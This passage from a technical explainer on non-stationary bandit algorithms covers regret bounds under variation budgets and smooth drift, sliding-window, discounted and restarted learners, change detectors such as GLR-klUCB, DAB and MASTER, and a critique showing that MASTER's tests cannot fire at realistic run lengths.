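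One requirement is that the learner cannot find the good arm in time. In a block of D rounds, each of the K arms gets D/K plays on average, which is too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than √(K/D). If the good arm's advantage ε is about this size, the learner plays the wrong arms for a substantial share of each block, and its total regret is of order εT.

The other is the variation budget. Each change of block moves the means by up to ε, and there are T/D blocks, so εT/D can be at most V. Short blocks allow a larger ε but use up the budget faster. Setting ε = √(K/D) and εT/D = V gives

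D = K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3) and εT = (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

With three pages, a million visitors and V = 1, each block is about 14,400 visitors long and the good page is better than the others by about 0.014. The company would face about 69 changes, each too small for it to identify the new best page before the next change.

Besbes and colleagues state the lower bound with a constant of 1/8. The last step of their printed proof subtracts about 0.536 from 0.5, which gives a negative number, so it doesn't support this value. Halving ε repairs the step and gives a constant of about 0.116. In this example, that means an unavoidable loss of about 1,670 clicks.

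This is consistent with the √T of Garivier and Moulines, because they fix the number of changes, whereas a variation budget allows more and more small changes as T grows. For S constant segments, the minimax regret is of order √(SKT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Substituting the T/D blocks of the hard case for S gives √(K/D) · T, which is the same as εT, so the two results agree on this environment. The higher power of T comes from the growing number of segments.

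### When regret grows in proportion to T

The T^(2/3) rate applies when V stays fixed as T grows, for example when a company's website gets more visitors in the same year. If the company runs the website for more years and tastes keep changing at the same pace, V grows with T.

If V grows as T^β, the minimax regret grows as T^((2+β)/3). The exponent is 5/6 for β = 1/2 and reaches 1 for β = 1. When V = vT, the block length is K^(1/3) · v^(−2/3), which doesn't depend on T. However long the learner runs, the best arm can change every few hundred rounds, and the learner never gets enough data within a block to tell which arm is best.

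Suppose the three pages' click probabilities can move by 0.001 per visitor. The blocks are then about 144 visitors long, and with the repaired constant the company loses at least about 0.017 clicks per visitor indefinitely. Besbes and colleagues note that this linear growth in regret agrees with an earlier finding for mean rewards that follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk.

When rewards change at a steady pace, no learner can therefore guarantee that its average loss tends to zero. A useful guarantee has to state the size of the average loss, which by the formula above grows with the cube root of the pace of change.

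### What smooth drift makes easier

The hard case under a variation budget has rewards that jump suddenly, but temperatures and seasonal demand usually change gradually. In *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, Jia, Xie and colleagues (2024) study how much gradual change reduces regret. They model each arm's mean reward as a curve over time, with the whole run rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1.

If the only restriction is a limit on how steep the reward curves are, the minimax regret is still of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, because a short slope can replace each jump. The rate falls to T^(3/5) for twice-smooth curves, which also have a limit on how fast their slope can change and so have no sharp bends. The simplest version of the proof uses two arms, one with a constant reward of zero and one whose reward drifts. Jia and colleagues extend the upper bound to k arms, with a factor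 of k^(4/5).

The lower bound comes from hiding dips in the drifting arm's reward curve. In each block of the run, the curve either stays flat, slightly above the other arm, or dips below it and comes back. If a block takes up a share s of the run and the slope is limited, the dip can be about s deep. If the slope must also change gradually, the dip can be only about s² deep, because the curve needs time to bend down and up again. With β levels of smoothness, the depth is about s^β.

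The learner has sT rounds to notice the dip. It probably fails if depth² × sT is no more than about 1, so the worst block has s = T^(−1/(2β+1)). Multiplying the depth by T gives regret of order T^((β+1)/(2β+1)).

| Restriction on the curves | Block length for T = 1,000,000 | Depth of the dip | Growth of regret | Value at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited slope (β = 1) | 10,000 | 0.010 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
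| Twice smooth (β = 2) | 63,100 | 0.0040 | T^(3/5) | 3,980 |
| Three times smooth (β = 3) | 139,000 | 0.0027 | at least T^(4/7) | 2,680 |

These figures leave out constants, so only their relative sizes mean anything.

The algorithm that attains T^(3/5) regret divides time into equal blocks, restarts at the beginning of each, and does not estimate trends. In each block it plays the drifting arm until that arm's total reward falls below a set negative limit, then plays the constant arm until the next restart. It can lose a lot if the drifting arm recovers just after the switch, but only if that arm's reward curve crosses zero steeply. A curve whose slope changes gradually needs time to become steep, so several blocks with small losses separate each high-loss crossing from the nearest point where the curve was level, which keeps the average loss per block small.

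For β of 3 or more, Jia and colleagues only conjecture that some algorithm matches the lower bound. If they are right, very smooth drift would be almost as easy to handle as no change, because the exponent in the regret bound approaches 1/2 as β grows. A company would also have to know that its visitors' tastes drift without sudden changes in speed or direction, and a single advertising campaign could cause such a change.

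### Low static and dynamic regret together

A learner that explores enough to follow changes may do worse than one that only looks for the best fixed arm. With K arms and T rounds divided into S segments with constant reward distributions, the optimal worst-case rates are √(KT) for static regret, measured against the best fixed arm, and √(SKT) for dynamic regret, measured against the best arm in each segment. Reaching the dynamic rate generally requires exploring in about √(S/T) of all rounds, but exploring in more than about 1/√T of them can push static regret above its optimal rate. With a million rounds and 100 segments, the dynamic rate requires about 10,000 exploratory rounds, while more than about 1,000 can push static regret above its optimal rate.

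Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, give the first algorithm that attains both rates at once, up to logarithmic factors. They use the fact that static regret can be negative. If a neglected arm becomes good and the learner finds it, the learner collects more reward than the best fixed arm would, and this surplus can offset the regret from exploring. If no neglected arm ever improves, the learner can explore very little without adding to its dynamic regret.

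The paper's introductory example has two arms and divides the rounds into blocks. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 during one spell of L rounds in each block and 0 otherwise. With a million rounds, there are 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds each, and L is at most 500. In each block, the learner can either ignore arm 2 or try it in about 3% of rounds and stay with it while its reward is 1.

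| Strategy in a block | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore arm 2 | 0 | L/2 |
| Try arm 2 | at most 32 − L/2 | at most 32 |

If the learner knew L, it could ignore arm 2 whenever L was 64 or less and try it otherwise. Static regret would then never be positive, and dynamic regret would be at most 32 per block, or about 32,000 in total. The learner doesn't know L, so it chooses between the strategies at random and adjusts the probabilities as it learns. Qian and Wei use Blackwell approachability, a method for keeping several running totals within limits at once, to prove that this nearly matches what the learner could do with advance knowledge. Their full algorithm applies the same idea to any number of arms.

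The result holds only if the learner observes each arm's mean reward without noise and knows the number of changes in advance. The environment must also be oblivious, meaning that all changes are fixed beforehand and do not depend on the learner's actions. Website clicks violate the no-noise condition. A single visit to page C is not enough to detect a rise in its click probability, and the additional trials needed would push the algorithm's static regret above the optimal rate.

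Qian and Wei prove that the last condition is essential. Extending a 2021 result by Marinov and Zimmert, they consider an environment that raises the reward of a neglected arm, then lowers it as soon as the learner discovers the improvement. The learner gives up reward to explore but never benefits from the better arm. Against such an environment, a learner with optimal static regret must have dynamic regret of order S√T instead of √(ST), which is ten times as much for 100 segments. This holds even when rewards are free of noise and the learner knows S.

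## Forgetting old data with discounts, windows and restarts

In the simulation with two changes, UCB1 was slow to leave an arm that had become worse, because it averaged the arm's new rewards with about 2,000 outdated ones. A learner can avoid this by gradually reducing the weight of old rewards, by dropping them after a fixed number of rounds, or by erasing all its data at regular intervals. Each method leaves the learner with less data, so it has to explore more. The main difficulty is choosing how fast to forget.

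### Discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB

Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB in 2006, and Garivier and Moulines proved a regret bound for it. The algorithm gives a reward that is k rounds old a weight of γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. It plays each arm once and from then on plays the arm with the highest index:

index = weighted average reward + 2√(ξ ln N / n)

Here n is the total weight of the arm's past plays, N is the total weight of all plays, and ξ is a constant above 1/2. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which acts as the length of the algorithm's memory. With γ = 0.999, the memory is 1,000 rounds. A reward from 1,000 rounds ago has a weight of 0.37 and one from 5,000 rounds ago has a weight of 0.007, so the weight of old data keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

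Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, gives full weight to the last τ rounds and none to earlier ones:

index = average reward in the window + √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / n)

where n now counts the arm's plays within the window. The learner has to store its last τ actions and rewards, whereas discounted UCB needs only a few running totals.

Suppose the website uses a window of 430 visitors. If pages B and C swap click probabilities, the old clicks have no influence after 430 more visitors. But the learner also loses the evidence against pages it was right to reject. A page with no visitors in the window has an unlimited margin, so the learner must show it again. Over 10,000 visitors, it must show every page at least about 23 times, however harmful the page is. UCB1 tries a rejected page less and less often, but a learner with a sliding window keeps trying it at a steady rate.

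### The two costs of a window

The regret bound for sliding-window UCB comes from counting how often the learner plays an arm when that arm is not the best. Let M be the number of changes in T rounds, and let Δ be the arm's smallest gap at any time when it is not the best. Each such play has one of three causes:

- **Relearning.** The window holds too few plays of the arm. As in the proof for UCB1, the arm's margin is at most half the gap once the window holds 4ξ ln τ / Δ² plays. Divide the run into T/τ blocks of τ rounds. Every earlier play in the same block is still in the window, so each block allows only about 4ξ ln τ / Δ² plays of this kind.
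- **Stale data.** For τ rounds after a change, the window contains rewards from before it. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the learner plays the bad arm in all of these rounds. This adds up to at most τM plays.
- **Estimation errors.** In the remaining rounds the window has enough plays, all from the current distributions. The learner then plays the bad arm only if an average is off by more than its margin, which has a probability of order (ln τ)/τ per round.

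UCB1's margin grows with time, which limits its estimation errors to 3.3 expected plays in the whole run. The sliding-window margin stops growing once t reaches τ, so errors continue at a constant rate. Their total is of the same order as the relearning cost, and the theorem combines the two:

E[plays of the bad arm] ≤ C · (T/τ) ln τ + τM + (ln τ)²

The factor C is always above 2/Δ². If we ignore C and replace ln τ with ln T, the sum of the two main terms is smallest when they are equal. This happens at τ = √(T ln T / M), where the sum is 2√(MT ln T). For a fixed number of changes and fixed gaps, regret therefore grows as √(T ln T), which is within a factor of √(ln T) of the lower bound from the previous section.

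### Windows that are too long or too short

Garivier and Moulines recommend twice this length, τ = 2√(T ln T / M), for rewards between 0 and 1. With 10,000 rounds and two changes, the window is 429 rounds long. The table compares it with a window ten times shorter and one ten times longer. The last column restores the factor C, set to 12.5, its lower limit for an arm with a gap of 0.4.

| Window τ | Relearning, (T/τ) ln τ | Stale data, 2τ | Sum | Sum with C = 12.5 |
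|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 876 | 86 | 962 | 11,035 |
| 429 | 141 | 858 | 1,000 | 2,624 |
| 4,292 | 19 | 8,584 | 8,604 | 8,828 |

The long window is bad because the learner may rely on stale data for most of the run. Without C, the short window looks as good as the recommended one, but with C the short window's bound exceeds the total number of rounds. Three arms get only about 14 plays each in 43 rounds. The 95% confidence interval around an average of 14 rewards has a half-width of about 0.36, so the learner can't reliably tell even quite different arms apart.

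Smaller gaps need longer windows. With C at its lower limit, the best window is about 580 rounds for a gap of 0.4 and about 2,600 for a gap of 0.1. For the gap of 0.1, the bound exceeds 10,000 plays for every window, so it guarantees nothing about pages A and B on a site with 10,000 visitors.

In their simulation with two changes, Garivier and Moulines used a longer window than their formula recommends. They give its length as 4√(n ln T), which is about 1,214 rounds if n means T. Their discount factor was 0.9975, which gives a memory of 400 rounds. Discounted UCB did almost as well as the sliding window, even though its proven bound, of order √(MT) ln T, is larger by a factor of √(ln T). Both methods switched arms faster than EXP3.S, which is designed for arbitrary reward sequences, although Garivier and Moulines had tuned EXP3.S too.

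If changes occur at a steady rate of r per round, the window should not grow with T. The formula for its length becomes 2√(ln(1/r) / r), which gives about 166 rounds for one change every 1,000 rounds. Regret then grows in proportion to T, as the lower bounds in the previous section require.

### Restarting an adversarial algorithm

Besbes and colleagues take a different approach for environments with a variation budget V. Their algorithm, Rexp3, runs an older algorithm called Exp3 in batches of D rounds and erases everything between batches. Exp3 is an adversarial algorithm, meaning that its guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, even one that an opponent has chosen. In each batch it works as follows:

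1. Give every arm a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an arm at random. Its probability is p = (1 − ρ) · (its share of the total weight) + ρ/K, where ρ is a small exploration rate.
3. Divide the observed reward by p, and count the reward of every other arm as zero. This makes each arm's estimate correct on average, because the learner sees the arm's reward only with probability p.
4. Multiply the chosen arm's weight by exp(ρ · estimate / K).

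Exp3 guarantees low static regret, but that alone does not ensure low dynamic regret. Restarting it helps because, in a short batch, playing the best fixed arm throughout is almost as good as playing the best arm at each step.

To see this, suppose that no arm's mean moves by more than v within a batch. If the best fixed arm were ever more than 2v behind some other arm, it would be behind that arm throughout the batch, since each of the two can move by at most v. It would then not be the best fixed arm. Following it therefore loses at most 2v per round, or 2vD per batch. These losses add up to at most 2DV over the whole run, because the batches share the variation budget. Exp3's own regret against the best fixed arm is at most 2√(e − 1) · √(DK ln K) in each batch, so

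Regret ≤ (T/D + 1) · 2√(e − 1) · √(DK ln K) + 2DV

The two terms again represent relearning and stale data. The batch length that balances them is

D = (K ln K)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3), rounded up

and the regret is then of order (K ln K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound except for the logarithm of K. With three pages, a million visitors and V = 1, a batch lasts about 14,900 visitors and the exploration rate is 1.1%. The guarantee allows a loss of about 69,000 clicks, some 40 times the 1,670 in the lower bound.

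Besbes and colleagues tested Rexp3 on two arms whose means rose and fell as sine waves, repeating each test 20,000 times. With a fixed variation budget of 3 and runs of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew as √T, they measured an exponent of 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. They regard the results as support for the theory, but all ten measured exponents were higher than predicted. These runs may be too short to show the eventual rate.

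The proof needs Exp3 because UCB1's guarantee assumes that means are constant within each batch. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that some UCB algorithms can also be analysed directly. Wei and Srivastava restart MOSS, the UCB variant without the extra logarithmic factor, and treat arms as tied if their means differ by less than twice the movement in the batch. This removes the logarithm of K and attains the optimal order. Their sliding-window version of MOSS also attains the optimal order. For three pages, however, the order improves by a factor of only 1.03, and the much larger constants raise the guarantee to about 757,000 clicks.

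Under the same variation budget, their bound for discounted UCB has an extra factor of ln T, which they attribute to the old rewards that discounting never entirely removes. Restarts, by contrast, discard recent data along with old data, so regret accumulates quickly after each one. A company therefore can't choose a method by the optimal order alone. Discounting needs the least memory, and in Garivier and Moulines' tests it lost little performance.

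### Linear rewards and continuous actions

A recommendation system may need to choose from a different set of advertisements for each visitor. Linear bandits handle this by describing each action as a list of numbers, called a feature vector. The mean reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, so a click on one advertisement also provides information about others. The path length P measures how much the environment changes, as the total distance that the vector of coefficients moves.

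When the set of available actions changes over time, earlier restarted and discounted algorithms had regret bounds of order T^(3/4) · P^(1/4). *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) improves this to T^(2/3) · P^(1/3), ignoring logarithms and the number of features. With a million rounds and P = 1, the old expression is about 31,600 and the new one is 10,000. The new rate matches the lower bound's dependence on T and P.

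The proof treats drift within a block as an error in the learner's model. If the coefficients move by a distance p during a block and no feature vector is longer than L, then a model with fixed coefficients is off by at most Lp on each mean reward. Some existing algorithms can handle this error without knowing its size, with added regret in each round proportional to the error. Restarting such an algorithm every D rounds gives total regret of order T/√D + DP, the same trade-off as in Rexp3. The learner still has to know P to choose D.

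Prices and dosages are continuous, so the learner can't try every action. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (Liu, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) studies losses that are convex functions of d variables, when the learner observes only the loss at the point it tries. Its first algorithm runs many copies of gradient descent over different, overlapping time intervals and gives more weight to the copies that have performed better. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at no less than some minimum rate, the regret is of order d√(ST) over S constant segments and d^(2/3) · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) with a variation budget V. Both rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

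Without strong convexity, the same algorithm guarantees only √d · S^(1/4) · T^(3/4). A second algorithm restores the √(ST) rate, but its guarantee includes a factor of d^(5/2), which is 316 for ten variables, and its running time is not polynomial. The faster rate is therefore not yet practical for general convex losses. The tuned versions of both algorithms also assume that the amount of change is known.

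### Drifting transitions in Markov decision processes

UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm for MDPs described earlier, builds its confidence sets from all past data. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) estimates these sets from only the last W steps. This is enough if only the rewards drift, but drifting transitions create a problem that bandits don't have.

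Suppose a robot is in a room with a red button and a green button. One opens the door and the other does nothing, and from time to time they swap roles. The robot presses red while green is the working button, and after a swap it presses green. If both trials are in the window, the data combine observations from two MDPs and suggest a third, in which neither button opens the door. That third MDP never existed, because one press of the working button was always enough to leave.

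Drifting transitions undermine the regret proof for UCRL2, which depends on the diameter of the MDP, the expected number of steps to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. In a constant environment, the real MDP probably lies in the confidence set, so the learner's optimistic model has a diameter no larger than the real one. Once transitions drift, the real MDP can fall outside the set, and the learner's model may then have a very large diameter. A shorter window doesn't solve this, because it can still combine data from before and after a change.

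Cheung and colleagues' remedy is confidence widening, which adds a fixed amount η to the radius of every confidence set for transitions. If the transitions move by less than η during a window, the real MDP stays inside the widened set. Leaving out the diameter, the numbers of states and actions, and logarithms, the regret has three parts:

T/√W + ηT + VW/η

The first term is the regret from learning from W steps at a time, and the second is the regret from extra optimism in every step. The third covers windows in which the transitions move by more than η, including those in which the robot's buttons swap. The variation budget allows at most about V/η separate windows like this, each with a loss of order W. Choosing η = √(VW/T) and W = √(T/V) gives regret of order V^(1/4) · T^(3/4), the rate they prove. For a million steps and V = 1, the window is 1,000 steps, η is about 0.03, and the regret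 expression is about 31,600, three times its value for bandits.

### Tuning the window with a second bandit

The formulas for windows, batches and discounts all require the number of changes or the variation budget, which a company rarely knows in advance. Bandit-over-bandit tuning, also from Cheung and colleagues, treats the choice of window as another bandit problem. It divides the run into blocks of H rounds. At the start of each block, an upper bandit such as Exp3 picks a window from a short list, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to H. A fresh sliding-window learner uses that window for the block, and its total reward over the block becomes the upper bandit's reward.

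This tuning adds regret in two ways. The upper bandit makes only T/H choices, each affecting up to H in reward, so its regret is of order H · √(T/H) = √(TH). The lower learner starts afresh in every block, which adds about T/√H even if nothing changes. These two amounts are equal at H = √T, where both are T^(3/4). For linear bandits, Hu and colleagues accordingly give the earlier result as T^(2/3) · P^(1/3) + T^(3/4), under a condition on the available actions.

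With a million rounds, the added term exceeds the other unless P is above about 32. In a slowly changing environment, the learner may therefore lose more by searching for a good window than it would lose to the changes if it knew P. Restarts triggered by a change detector, covered in the next section, can avoid this extra loss. In MDPs, Cheung and colleagues' bound is already of order T^(3/4), and they show that a similar upper bandit keeps this rate without knowing V in advance.

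The upper bandit's trials also matter for safety, because it can only detect that a window is too long by letting a learner act on stale data for a whole block.

DeepMind's Agent57 used a sliding-window bandit to control a deep reinforcement learning agent. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that it was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to exceed a standard human benchmark on every game in a set of 57 Atari video games. A neural network represented 32 policies, each with its own exploration rate and discount on future rewards. The bandit chose one of these policies before each episode and received the episode's score as its reward.

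The games stayed the same, but each policy's expected score changed as the network learned, so data from early in training became misleading. While collecting training data, the bandit used a window of 160 episodes, an average of five per policy, and chose a policy at random half the time. For evaluation, the window was 3,600 episodes and the bandit chose at random only 1% of the time. The algorithm dropped the logarithm from the margin, so the sliding-window theorem doesn't apply.

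Adding a bandit of this kind to an earlier agent, R2D2, raised its average score on ten difficult games by close to 20%, on a scale capped at 100% for human performance. In some games, the preferred policy shifted during training from short-sighted and exploratory to far-sighted and less exploratory. These tests compared agents with and without the whole bandit, so they do not measure how much the window alone contributed. Random choices were also harmless because the games were simulated and a failed episode wasted only computing time.

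## Detecting change when its rate is unknown

Windows and scheduled restarts work well only if their length suits the rate of change, and tuning them with a second bandit can add regret of order T^(3/4). A change detector avoids having to choose a length because it restarts the learner only when the rewards show evidence of a change.

### A change-point test for one arm

GLR-klUCB (Besson and colleagues, 2022) combines a UCB algorithm with the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test. The input is the list of rewards from one arm since the last restart, in order. If the list has n rewards, the test considers every point s at which it could be split in two. As Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *DAL*, it computes the average x₁ of the first s rewards, the average x₂ of the rest and the overall average x, and then

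G(s) = s · I(x₁, x) + (n − s) · I(x₂, x)

where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Lai–Robbins bound. For clicks, G(s) is the logarithm of a ratio: how much more probable the data are with two click probabilities, one on each side of the split, than with a single one. The test signals a change when the largest G(s) reaches a threshold. In their experiments the threshold is

ln(n^(3/2) / δ)

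where δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. The threshold rises with n because a longer list has more splits at which chance alone could produce a high value.

In the simulation with two changes, the arm that UCB1 was slow to leave had given about 2,000 rewards with a mean of 0.9 when its mean fell to 0.4. With δ = 0.01, the threshold is about 16, and G reaches it after 22 plays at the new mean if the rewards match their means. UCB1 needed roughly 6,300 plays before the arm's average fell far enough for it to switch.

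After an alarm, GLR-klUCB can erase the data of all arms or only those of the arm that changed. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, erase everything because earlier experiments found no clear advantage in keeping the other arms' data. A false alarm therefore makes the learner try every arm again.

### Forced exploration

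The test detects a change quickly only on an arm that the learner plays often. Suppose the website will get a million visitors, and page C's click probability jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 halfway through. By the earlier rough calculation, UCB1 is then showing page C about once in 10,000 visits. The test needs 50 or 60 showings at the new click probability, which at that pace would take more than the remaining half million visitors. UCB1 may show page C more often once it records some of the new clicks, but the wait for even the first of them grows in proportion to the length of the run.

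The remedy is forced exploration, in which the learner sets aside a share p of all rounds to play every arm in turn. In the table, δ is 0.001, page B was the best before the change, and clicks match their expected numbers. Only forced showings count towards detection.

| Forced share p | Showings of C needed after the change | Visitors until detection | Clicks lost to the delay | Clicks lost to forced showings | Total |
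|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61 | 183,000 | 36,600 | 130 | 36,700 |
| 1% | 56 | 16,800 | 3,400 | 1,300 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 65 | 1,950 | 390 | 13,300 | 13,700 |

The total is lowest at a share of about 1.6%, where the two losses are equal.

In general, forced exploration costs of order pT. Each arm gets one forced play every K/p rounds, and a detector needs of order log T plays, so M changes cost of order M · (K/p) · log T in delays. The two costs balance at

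p = √(KM log T / T)

This formula requires the number of changes, M. Huang and colleagues avoid this requirement by starting with the exploration rate for one change and raising it after every alarm. The rate in the k-th interval between alarms is proportional to √(kK log T / T). With a constant of 1, the website would begin at 0.64% and reach 1.3% after three alarms. The total regret is of the same order as it would be if the learner knew M.

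Small changes take much longer to detect, because the number of plays needed grows with the inverse square of the change. Suppose page A rises from 0.5 to 0.65, making it only 0.05 better than page B. At a forced share of 1%, the test takes about 530 showings, or 159,000 visitors, and the delay loses about 8,000 clicks, more than twice the loss from page C's much larger jump.

Forced exploration, like a sliding window, keeps exposing people to harmful arms at a steady rate. Limiting that exposure requires a separate safety budget.

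### Detection Augmented Bandits

GLR-klUCB pairs a specific detector with a specific bandit algorithm. Huang and colleagues generalize it to Detection Augmented Bandits (DAB), which work with any standard bandit algorithm that has near-optimal worst-case regret and any detector whose delay grows only with log T. The detector can use all the data, but the bandit algorithm learns only from its own plays, so its usual regret bound still holds between restarts.

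The regret bound adds up five losses:

- False alarms, each of which the proof counts as ruining the whole run.
- Late detections, which it treats in the same way.
- The bandit algorithm's ordinary regret in each of the M + 1 segments.
- The delay after each change.
- The forced rounds.

The first two are negligible if δ is below 1/T. Each of the others is at most of order √(KMT log T), which is within a factor of √(log T) of the lower bound.

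This guarantee holds only if each segment is long enough for the detector to flag the previous change and then collect enough data to detect the next one. This requires segments on the order of √(T log T) rounds. For a million visitors, that is about 3,700 visitors if constants are ignored, but the constants matter. In the example with a forced share of 1%, detecting page C's jump took 16,800 visitors, so changes every 10,000 visitors would break the condition.

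The proof also uses a more cautious test than the experiments do. With δ near 1/T, as in the proof, the threshold in the 1% example is about 90 instead of 18, so the detector would need more than 300 showings of page C instead of 56. The guarantee was therefore proved for a different tuning of the detector than the one used in the experiments.

AdSwitch (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) doesn't need the condition on spacing. It stops playing arms that look inferior but samples them again at random times, using longer series of plays to look for smaller changes. It was one of the first two algorithms to achieve near-optimal dynamic regret without advance knowledge of the changes. But Huang and colleagues report that it takes far more computation than GLR-klUCB, and that in earlier experiments it did worse than algorithms that ignore change.

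### MASTER

These detectors look for changes in individual arms, which is impractical when the learner chooses among policies in an MDP. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduces MASTER, which instead checks whether the learner's performance is still consistent with an unchanging environment. MASTER can be built around many existing algorithms.

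The base algorithm has to supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, such as the highest upper confidence bound in UCB1. It also has to supply a function ρ(t), typically of order 1/√t, that limits how far the average reward over t rounds can fall below this estimate if the environment does not change.

MASTER works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. In each block it runs copies of the base algorithm at several time scales:

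1. One copy covers the whole block.
2. MASTER also divides the block into intervals of every smaller power of two. Each interval of length ℓ in a block of length L gets its own fresh copy with probability ρ(L)/ρ(ℓ), which is √(ℓ/L) if ρ is proportional to 1/√t.
3. In every round, the copy with the shortest interval chooses the action and learns from the reward. The other copies pause.

A block of 1,024 rounds contains 16 intervals of length 64. MASTER starts a copy on each with probability 1/4, so on average four of these copies run, for 256 rounds in total. For single rounds the probability is 1/32, and about 32 copies run. Fresh copies provide the exploration that a detector needs. Short copies can reveal large changes, and longer ones reveal smaller changes. MASTER checks for large changes often because they do more harm.

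MASTER uses two tests to decide when to restart. Test 1 detects improvements. When a copy finishes, MASTER compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. If the average is much higher, some action must have improved. On the website, a short copy could discover page C's new click probability of 0.8 while the main copy's estimate is still at most about 0.6. Test 2 detects deterioration by checking whether average rewards in the block have fallen well below the optimistic estimates, as they would if page B's click probability dropped to 0.4. If either test detects a change, MASTER discards everything and starts again with a block of one round.

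Wei and Luo prove that the dynamic regret is of the order of the smaller of

√(ST) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T

where S is the number of constant segments and V is the variation budget. This leaves out logarithms and factors such as the number of arms. The result covers ordinary, contextual and linear bandits and MDPs with episodes of fixed length, and no algorithm can achieve a better order even if it knows S and V. For MDPs without episodes, MASTER also needs to know the maximum diameter, or else it has extra regret of order T^(3/4).

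Outside ordinary and contextual bandits, no earlier method had reached the √(ST) rate, even when the learner knew S. Fixed windows and scheduled restarts had reached only S^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With ten segments (S) in a million rounds (T), the older rate gives about 21,500 and the new one about 3,200.

### Why MASTER's tests do not fire in practice

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examine the constants behind these rates. Test 1 fires only if the difference in average reward is at least

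54 (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ) · ρ(ℓ)

where ℓ is the length of the copy. Test 2 has 18 in place of 54 and uses the number of rounds since the block began. All rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever measure a difference above 1. Wei and Luo's assumptions also require ρ(t) to be at least 1/√t, and no copy is longer than T. This gives a minimum for each threshold. The table uses δ = 1, the most favourable value conceivable, although the theory requires a much smaller δ.

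| Rounds T | Lowest possible threshold, Test 1 | Lowest possible threshold, Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 34.6 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| 1.24 billion | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Test 1 therefore cannot fire in runs shorter than about 1.24 billion rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues give this figure for both tests, but by the same arithmetic Test 2 can fire from about 80 million rounds. Even then, it would fire only if the estimates were close to 1 and nearly all rewards were 0. With the function ρ that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, the minimum rises to 143 billion rounds for two arms. If the differences in reward never exceed 0.1, the minimum is at least 313 billion rounds, even under the more favourable assumptions.

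The regret bound has the same problem. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that it is never smaller than

24 (log₂ T + 1) · ln T · √T · (1 + 15 ln T)

For a million visitors, the bound is about 1.4 billion lost clicks, although the company could lose at most a million. The bound stays above T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. This is consistent with Wei and Luo's theorem, which describes how regret grows as T increases, but the theorem guarantees nothing for runs of any realistic length. If the tests never fire, MASTER only switches between fresh and older copies on a random schedule.

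### Simulations of MASTER and of change detectors

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested this on bandits with five arms and up to 100,000 rounds, averaging over 4,000 runs. In one set of problems, each change moved the means of randomly chosen arms by 0.1 to 0.4. In a harder set, the worst arm became the best by only 0.005 to 0.05, and the other arms stayed the same. The changes came at regular intervals or at random times. The table gives the average number of alarms in runs of 100,000 rounds with regularly spaced changes.

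| Changes in the run | MASTER, either set | GLR-klUCB, large changes | GLR-klUCB, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 136.9 | 83.8 |

MASTER never raised an alarm in any setting, as expected from the thresholds above. On the problems with large changes, its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted with 5% probability in every round. Random restarts tuned to the true rate of change did consistently better than MASTER there, and GLR-klUCB beat these tuned restarts in nearly every case. For simplicity, the researchers kept MASTER's block length fixed instead of letting it double, but this cannot explain the lack of alarms, since shorter blocks only raise the thresholds.

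GLR-klUCB missed most of the small changes. When a change came every 100 rounds, it also raised far fewer alarms than there were changes, so its low regret didn't depend on detecting every change.

Versions of the detector without forced exploration had even lower regret on the problems with large changes. Frequent restarts probably explain part of this, because UCB algorithms explore heavily when they have little data. The changes were also easy to notice, since they often affected the arm the learner was already playing. In theory, forced exploration is necessary because a long-neglected arm may improve while all the others stay the same, but this does not happen in these problems.

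Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli also helped develop DAB, so their comparison of regrets is not independent. Readers can check their calculation of the thresholds by hand.

### Larger problems, real data and drift

DAL (Detection Augmented Learning) extends DAB to linear, contextual and other structured bandits. When rewards are linear in d features, it needs to monitor only d suitably chosen actions, because any change in the coefficients must alter the mean reward of at least one of them. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL on simulated problems with 100 actions and 50,000 rounds, and on nine datasets that included news clicks, share prices and the effectiveness of COVID-19 treatments. Averaged over 15 runs, DAL had the lowest regret or the highest reward in every comparison, outperforming MASTER and discounting algorithms. The researchers didn't space out the changes to satisfy the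 theorem's condition.

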